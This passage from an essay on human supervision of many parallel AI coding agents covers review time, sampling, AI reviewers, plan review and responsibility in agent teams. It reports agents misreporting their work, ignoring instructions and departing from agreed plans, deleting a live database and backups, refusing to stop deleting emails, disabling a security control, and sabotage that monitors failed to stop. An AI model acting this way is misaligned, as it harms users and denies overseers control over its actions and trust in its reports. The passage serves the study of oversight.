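Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps plan which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on a dashboard which ones need attention. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks, once with the tool and once without. With it, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool made it easier to keep track of agents, but the developers didn't have to merge the code into a shared project or review it, and reviewing may well take more time than keeping track.

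In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did before auto mode became the default. This does not multiply fan-out by nine, because many of the interruptions that disappeared were approvals that took seconds, and someone still has to review the finished code. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he used auto mode for all his coding and usually had three or four sessions open, about as many as the developers at Microsoft.

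The same engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. Agents can work when nobody else is working, but people still have to fit the review into their day. If review takes a quarter of the agents' running time and he can spare six hours a day for it, he can check 24 hours of ag
work per day, whenever the agents did it.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. These are their own estimates, and they don't separate time spent managing agents from other work. If the estimates are right, each hour of attention had to cover more output than before.

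### The cost of babysitting

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that did a job in a way the user hadn't wanted, and found 6,623 such failures. In the largest group, 15.4%, the agent kept running without making progress. In another 13.0% it ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, and in 10.3% it misreported what it had done. One user who supervised most of an agent's actions found that this took several times longer than doing the work by hand.

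Agents asked for permission or input unnecessarily in only 1.2% of the failures reported on Reddit, and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. These shares don't show how common each failure is, because people who post on Reddit are not typical users and they post about what annoyed them most. But the shares suggest that asking too few questions can bother people as much as asking too many.

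Several of these failures make fan-out look better than it is. An agent that spends the night in a loop runs unattended for a long time without doing anything useful. Olsen and Goodrich excluded such time by counting only the time before a robot's progress fell below an acceptable level. False reports add to the effort of review, because the person can no longer rely on the agent's summary and has to look at the work itself.

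Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of these failures. The kinds that users considered most serious, such as an agent switching off a security control, tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. This may be partly because nobody can report a failure they never noticed, so the experiences reported in the survey come disproportionately from the visible cases.

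### Volume, speed, competence and competition

Hiring more people would ease some of the limits on supervision, but not all of them. The simplest limit is volume. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes each week after human review. At 10.8 minutes each, the reviews would take about 234 hours a week, or six people working full time. A large company can easily afford that. If agents produced a hundred times as much, the company would need about 600 reviewers, and the saving from using agents would start to disappear.

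Extra reviewers don't help when an agent acts too quickly for anyone to respond. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. In 60 of the incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous systems. In one case, a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

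Even when there is time to react, an agent may not stop when told to. One user watched an agent start deleting the emails in her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program, by which time she had lost more than 200 emails.

The collection covers cases that reached the news or caused controversy, so it can't show how often agents fail. It also includes many chatbots that only produced text. Still, in 152 incidents nobody noticed the error in time, so a faster stop button would not have helped. That is far more than the 60 in which people saw the problem too late.

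Competence also limits supervision. The baker can't tell whether the order form protects her customers' addresses, however long she looks at it. The fan-out formula has no term for this, because it is based on the assumption that *I* minutes of attention are enough to put the agent back on course. When the person is less competent at the work than the agent, her corrections can also make it worse. Hiring someone who understands the work solves the problem as long as such people exist and cost less than the agent saves.

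Competition can remove human supervision even when people have the time and skill to provide it. Suppose two studios build websites for small shops. One spends an hour checking each site, and the other delivers whatever its agents produce. The second can charge less, and if the faults are hard to see, its customers won't notice them until orders go missing. The careful studio then has to cut its checks, find customers who will pay for them, or lose business.

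The evidence for this pressure is indirect. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more code changes. These users may have been more productive anyway, but the figure still gives managers a reason to remove pauses. Users also start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, which suggests that many people drop safeguards for convenience even without pressure from competitors.

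Pressure does not always stop people from checking the work themselves. The Nuro engineer goes back to checking by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each step himself when he works on live systems, because he remains responsible for what happens. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most. Even so, they reserved their attention for actions that affected other people or were hard to undo.

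### Checking where mistakes cost most

Those engineers were reviewing by stakes and reversibility, giving careful attention to actions that could do serious or permanent harm and little or none to the rest. If one job in five gets the full 10.8 minutes and the others get a one-minute glance, the average review time falls to about three minutes. With 20-minute runs, fan-out then rises from 2.9 to 7.8.

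People can't easily tell which actions are dangerous. The agent that deleted the database used an access token issued for managing web addresses, but the token also gave it power over the live system. A person sorting tasks by risk would probably have classed that one as safe. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that people can undo an action only if someone designed the system to keep what they need to reverse it, such as a backup the agent cannot reach. Designers have to set this up before the agent starts.

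Undoing the agent's actions may not be enough either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

Sorting by reversibility also handles silent defects poorly. The order form that loses evening orders is easy to repair, so a reviewer would only glance at it. The fault could then go unnoticed, and the bakery can't recover the orders it loses in the meantime.

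When actions happen too fast for review, a person can only set limits beforehand. Hsu and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy for agents in finance. At the highest, a system may approve or decline a card payment within milliseconds, but software blocks anything outside its preset rules. A person sets those rules, can change them, and hears about problems afterwards, but has no say in any single payment. One level down, the agent handles the task and asks for help when it is unsure. Hsu and colleagues consider that handover the riskiest moment, the same problem Bainbridge saw in factories. They would also reject a company's claim that people approve an agent's actions if its records showed that those people approved them by reflex.

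### Checking a sample

Another way to save attention is to check a random sample properly and leave the rest. How well this works depends on whether the agent repeats its mistakes. Suppose an agent has described the bakery's forty photographs for blind visitors, and the designer reads eight of the descriptions. If ten of the forty call rye bread "chocolate cake", she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. She can then have the agent correct them all. If only one description is wrong, she has a 20% chance of finding it.

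Sampling is therefore a good way to judge an agent but is unlikely to catch a rare disaster. It also depends on the reviewer recognising faults when she sees them. Suppose 2% of an agent's jobs contain a silent defect and she checks 100 jobs. If she recognises every defect, the chance that she finds none is 13%. If she recognises only 39%, the share that people fixed in the coding study, that chance rises to 46%, and she may well conclude that the agent is reliable.

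A person who checks only a sample of an agent's work can decide whether to keep using the agent, and on what terms, but no longer controls individual results. Her role is like that of a manager who occasionally reads an employee's work. This is reasonable for photo descriptions, but for payments to suppliers she would also need firm limits on what the agent can spend.

### Letting AI do the checking

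Automated reviewers can read everything, and they don't get tired. They already stop many more blatantly dangerous commands than people do, and they can also find faults in finished work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test in which automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific software.

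The review stage also produced many false alarms. Different AI models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The developers chose the model that caught the most defects, although it also rejected the most sound changes.

That choice makes sense only if a person doesn't have to deal with each rejection. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty. At the chosen model's rates, the reviewer would reject nearly all of the 20 along with about 570 sound ones. A person who had to examine every rejection would save hardly any attention. In the astrophysics system, rejected work goes back to an agent, which can submit a tool up to five times.

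Reviewers can also find a fault and then let it through. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A system that used only the verdict would have lost those correct warnings. Of 232 rejections by the models in that study, 216 included evidence, either a specific input with the result it produced or a command the reviewer had run. A person can check such evidence quickly, even if she could not have found the fault herself, so it helps with limited competence as well as limited time, which few remedies do.

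The failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied suggest that such reviewers would have plenty to find. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The runs come from older systems and Claude annotated them, so the exact shares may not apply to current agents.

Warning a person is less dependable than blocking the action. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor had warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. If the software blocks by default, people can still overrule it and decide how many false alarms to tolerate. But they then see only what the software flags, so they also need to test it with planted faults. Otherwise they would not find out what it misses, and it may miss the same faults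 as the agent if both are built on the same model.

### Settling decisions in the plan

Reviewing a plan is attractive when agents run for a long time, because a one-page plan takes about as long to read before an eight-hour run as before a one-hour run. Review time then grows more slowly than the work, which is necessary if one person is to supervise more agents. Early review is also well timed, because in the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, half of the errors had occurred by 18% of the way through, usually long before anything visibly went wrong.

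People often approve plans with faults in them, and a one-page plan for eight hours of work leaves more decisions to the agent than a one-page plan for one hour. The agent may also depart from the plan. One Reddit user complained of approving a plan only for the agent to "quietly" do something else. This problem may be shrinking. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures that involved ignoring instructions or departing from plans and procedures fell from 31% to 21%, while the share that involved wasting time and resources or stopping too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people now trust agents with larger jobs.

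One recommendation is that agents offer a dry run, a preview of the whole job before anything takes effect, and then report progress against the user's goals instead of listing every action. The user would step in when the agent proposed a change to what they had agreed. The user would keep control over the aims, the limits and any choices anticipated in the plan. The agent would settle everything else, so it matters a great deal whether it recognises an unforeseen choice that the user would want to make.

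### Naming an agent to be responsible

When several agents share a job, each may leave problems to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers deliberately set two requirements that could not both be met: the software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

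To save money, the teams mostly let more sepsis cases go undetected than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the detection rate of the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so greater capability did not reliably widen or narrow the gap.

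Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix a problem when they found one. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people in a group often leave an emergency to someone else. Most of the gap on the sepsis task disappeared once the researchers accounted for testing the software and finding and fixing problems.

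Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software, worked better, raising the share of cases caught by 26 points averaged over the models. When the manager also wrote a document setting out what safety required, the gain was 32 points. The combination was the most reliable remedy on the news task too, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

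These results come only from Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. "Safer" also had a narrow meaning, since the software could catch more cases by treating more people at greater expense. The safety lead moved the team towards one of two conflicting goals without making it better at both.

A safety lead gives a person supervising many agents one place to send questions and one agent whose job is to look at the whole. She gains more control only if she uses that channel, because the lead is another agent and can misjudge what she wants. The hospital, not the lead, takes the blame for a missed case of sepsis, so it has good reason to make the central decision itself. On the patients in the test, catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A hospital manager could read that in one line of the plan and decide whether to pay it before the agents wrote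 any code.
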